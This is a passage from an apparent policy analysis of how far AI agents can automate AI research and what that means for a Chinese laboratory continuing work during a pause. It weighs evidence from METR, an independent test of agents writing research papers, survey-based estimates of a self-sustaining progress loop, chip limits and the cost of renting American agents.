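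CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that almost all the evidence on this subject comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. There may be one outside assessment. According to Globaia, a secondary source, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Globaia also says METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

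### A test with open research questions

In the most informative independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out whole research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments to write a paper on each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

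Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, which impressed the reviewers. Nine of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both started with sensible, ambitious ideas, dropped them after small, weak tests, and ended up with negative results that the evidence didn't support. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

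Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were low enough that bias probably didn't change the outcome. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, though newer models might still do better.

It is also unclear how much of frontier development consists of open questions like these. Much of it aims to improve something a computer can measure, such as training speed, and AI agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of that kind. AI systems are also good at reproducing known results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

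In the catch-up phase, a holdout's agents would mostly reproduce known methods, a task they are suited to. The solo phase would depend more on choosing among new ideas, which is where the agents were weakest.

That weakness may not last. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Models from 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and choosing well at a single point is easier than directing a project for a week.

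### Whether AI progress could feed itself

Better models make better agents, which could find the next improvement faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. If it is, a holdout with a fixed supply of both would progress faster even as ideas got harder to find; otherwise, its progress would slow down.

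They estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point then raises research effort by some unknown percentage, x. If the return to research is 1, efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage. The loop sustains itself if 0.065 × x is more than 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

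To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when its effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They add that it seems to be getting stronger.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would come to only 4% per point.

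The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on a return to research of 1, but Tadepalli's central estimate for language models is 1.89. With that estimate, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would be just enough. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends partly on staff having overstated their gains, which they probably did.

Even if AI systems greatly sped up AI research, a shortage of chips could limit progress. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a company where each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in research labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times faster. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would limit the speedup, and one said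 that a lack of chips was already delaying experiments.

If s is 1 and progress is proportional to research input, those guesses imply a weight for labour of 0.10 to 0.44. Under the rule for splitting compute, a fully automated laboratory would then give agents between 10% and 44% of its chips. The interviews took place in March 2024, before today's agents existed, and five people are too few to represent the field.

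A shortage of chips could also limit how much the agents' discoveries help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows too. In that case, a holdout that couldn't enlarge its training runs might stop making progress, however many ideas its agents produced.

### What agents a Chinese holdout would have

A holdout could run its own models as agents, along with any open-weight models already on its servers. Nobody could take these away, but they would be weaker than the best American agents at the start of a pause. The share of Anthropic's work that Claude "led" rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, and Chinese models trail by six to eight months. If agent ability lags by the same amount, a Chinese laboratory in August 2026 would have been roughly where Anthropic was around the start of the year, when agents led hardly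 any of its work.

Weaker models also need more chips to do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues infer from research on the trade-off between a model's quality and the compute it uses to answer that a one-point gain on the Epoch index is worth about 16% to 35% more agents. In early 2026, the leading closed model was ahead of the best open-weight one by an average of eight points, so a laboratory using the open model would need three to 11 times as much compute for the same effective labour. This range is very rough because the underlying studies date from 2023 and cover different tasks. The extra compute needed would shrink as the holdout caught up.

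The evidence on how well Chinese models would do as researchers is indirect. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on PortBench, the software-rewriting test, which is close to a research engineer's work. The gap looks much smaller in the Arena ratings, but these measure which answers people prefer, which is weak evidence of research ability. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic at 1,503 points and Alibaba at 1,449 in March 2026, which means voters would choose Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

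Neither test measures how much of a Chinese laboratory's model development its agents do. DeepSeek's job advertisements show interest in agents only as products. Any company's claim that its model had helped build the next one would also need checking. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety document for the models doesn't mention this. Repeating their experiment with a Chinese model would be a fairer test than comparing such announcements.

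The holdout could gain more from using American agents than from distilling American models. An agent rented from an American company runs on that company's chips, so the holdout could keep all of its own chips for experiments. At the median use inside OpenAI, agents for 1,000 Chinese researchers would cost about $140 million for a 230-day working year, which is little compared with the price of a large data centre. A pause that stopped training but let companies keep selling their best agents to anyone would therefore let the holdout buy research labour. Governments could forbid such sales, though the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported suggest that some access would continue.

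### Who gains from automated research

AI agents would most help a state with many chips and few researchers. A small, rich country that had bought large data centres could use agents in place of researchers it had never trained. China has many researchers and few chips, so in open competition, automation would probably widen the American lead.

The American laboratories would not be racing during a pause, so the holdout's own speed would matter more than its share of the total. In the example, very good agents multiplied the holdout's research input by 1.7. In the earlier calculation for s = 1, that would increase its progress during a 20-month solo phase from about six months' worth to 11. Agents could therefore reduce the time gained from a pause even if they favour the side with more chips.

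AI systems could also help Chinese engineers work around slow chips and unreliable software, which takes up much of their time. OpenAI reports that its coding agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and that one team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. If Chinese agents became as good at this, researchers might be able to run more experiments on the same hardware.

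AI agents would do less to ease China's shortage of people who can lead a large training run. Chinese universities already produce plenty of graduates who can write code and run tests, which is the work agents do best. The few hundred training leads decide which problem gets the next month of computing power, recognise when a test failed only because it was too small, and drop approaches that aren't working. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at much the same tasks. Until agents improve at these tasks, using more of them would give the same few people more proposals and results to judge.
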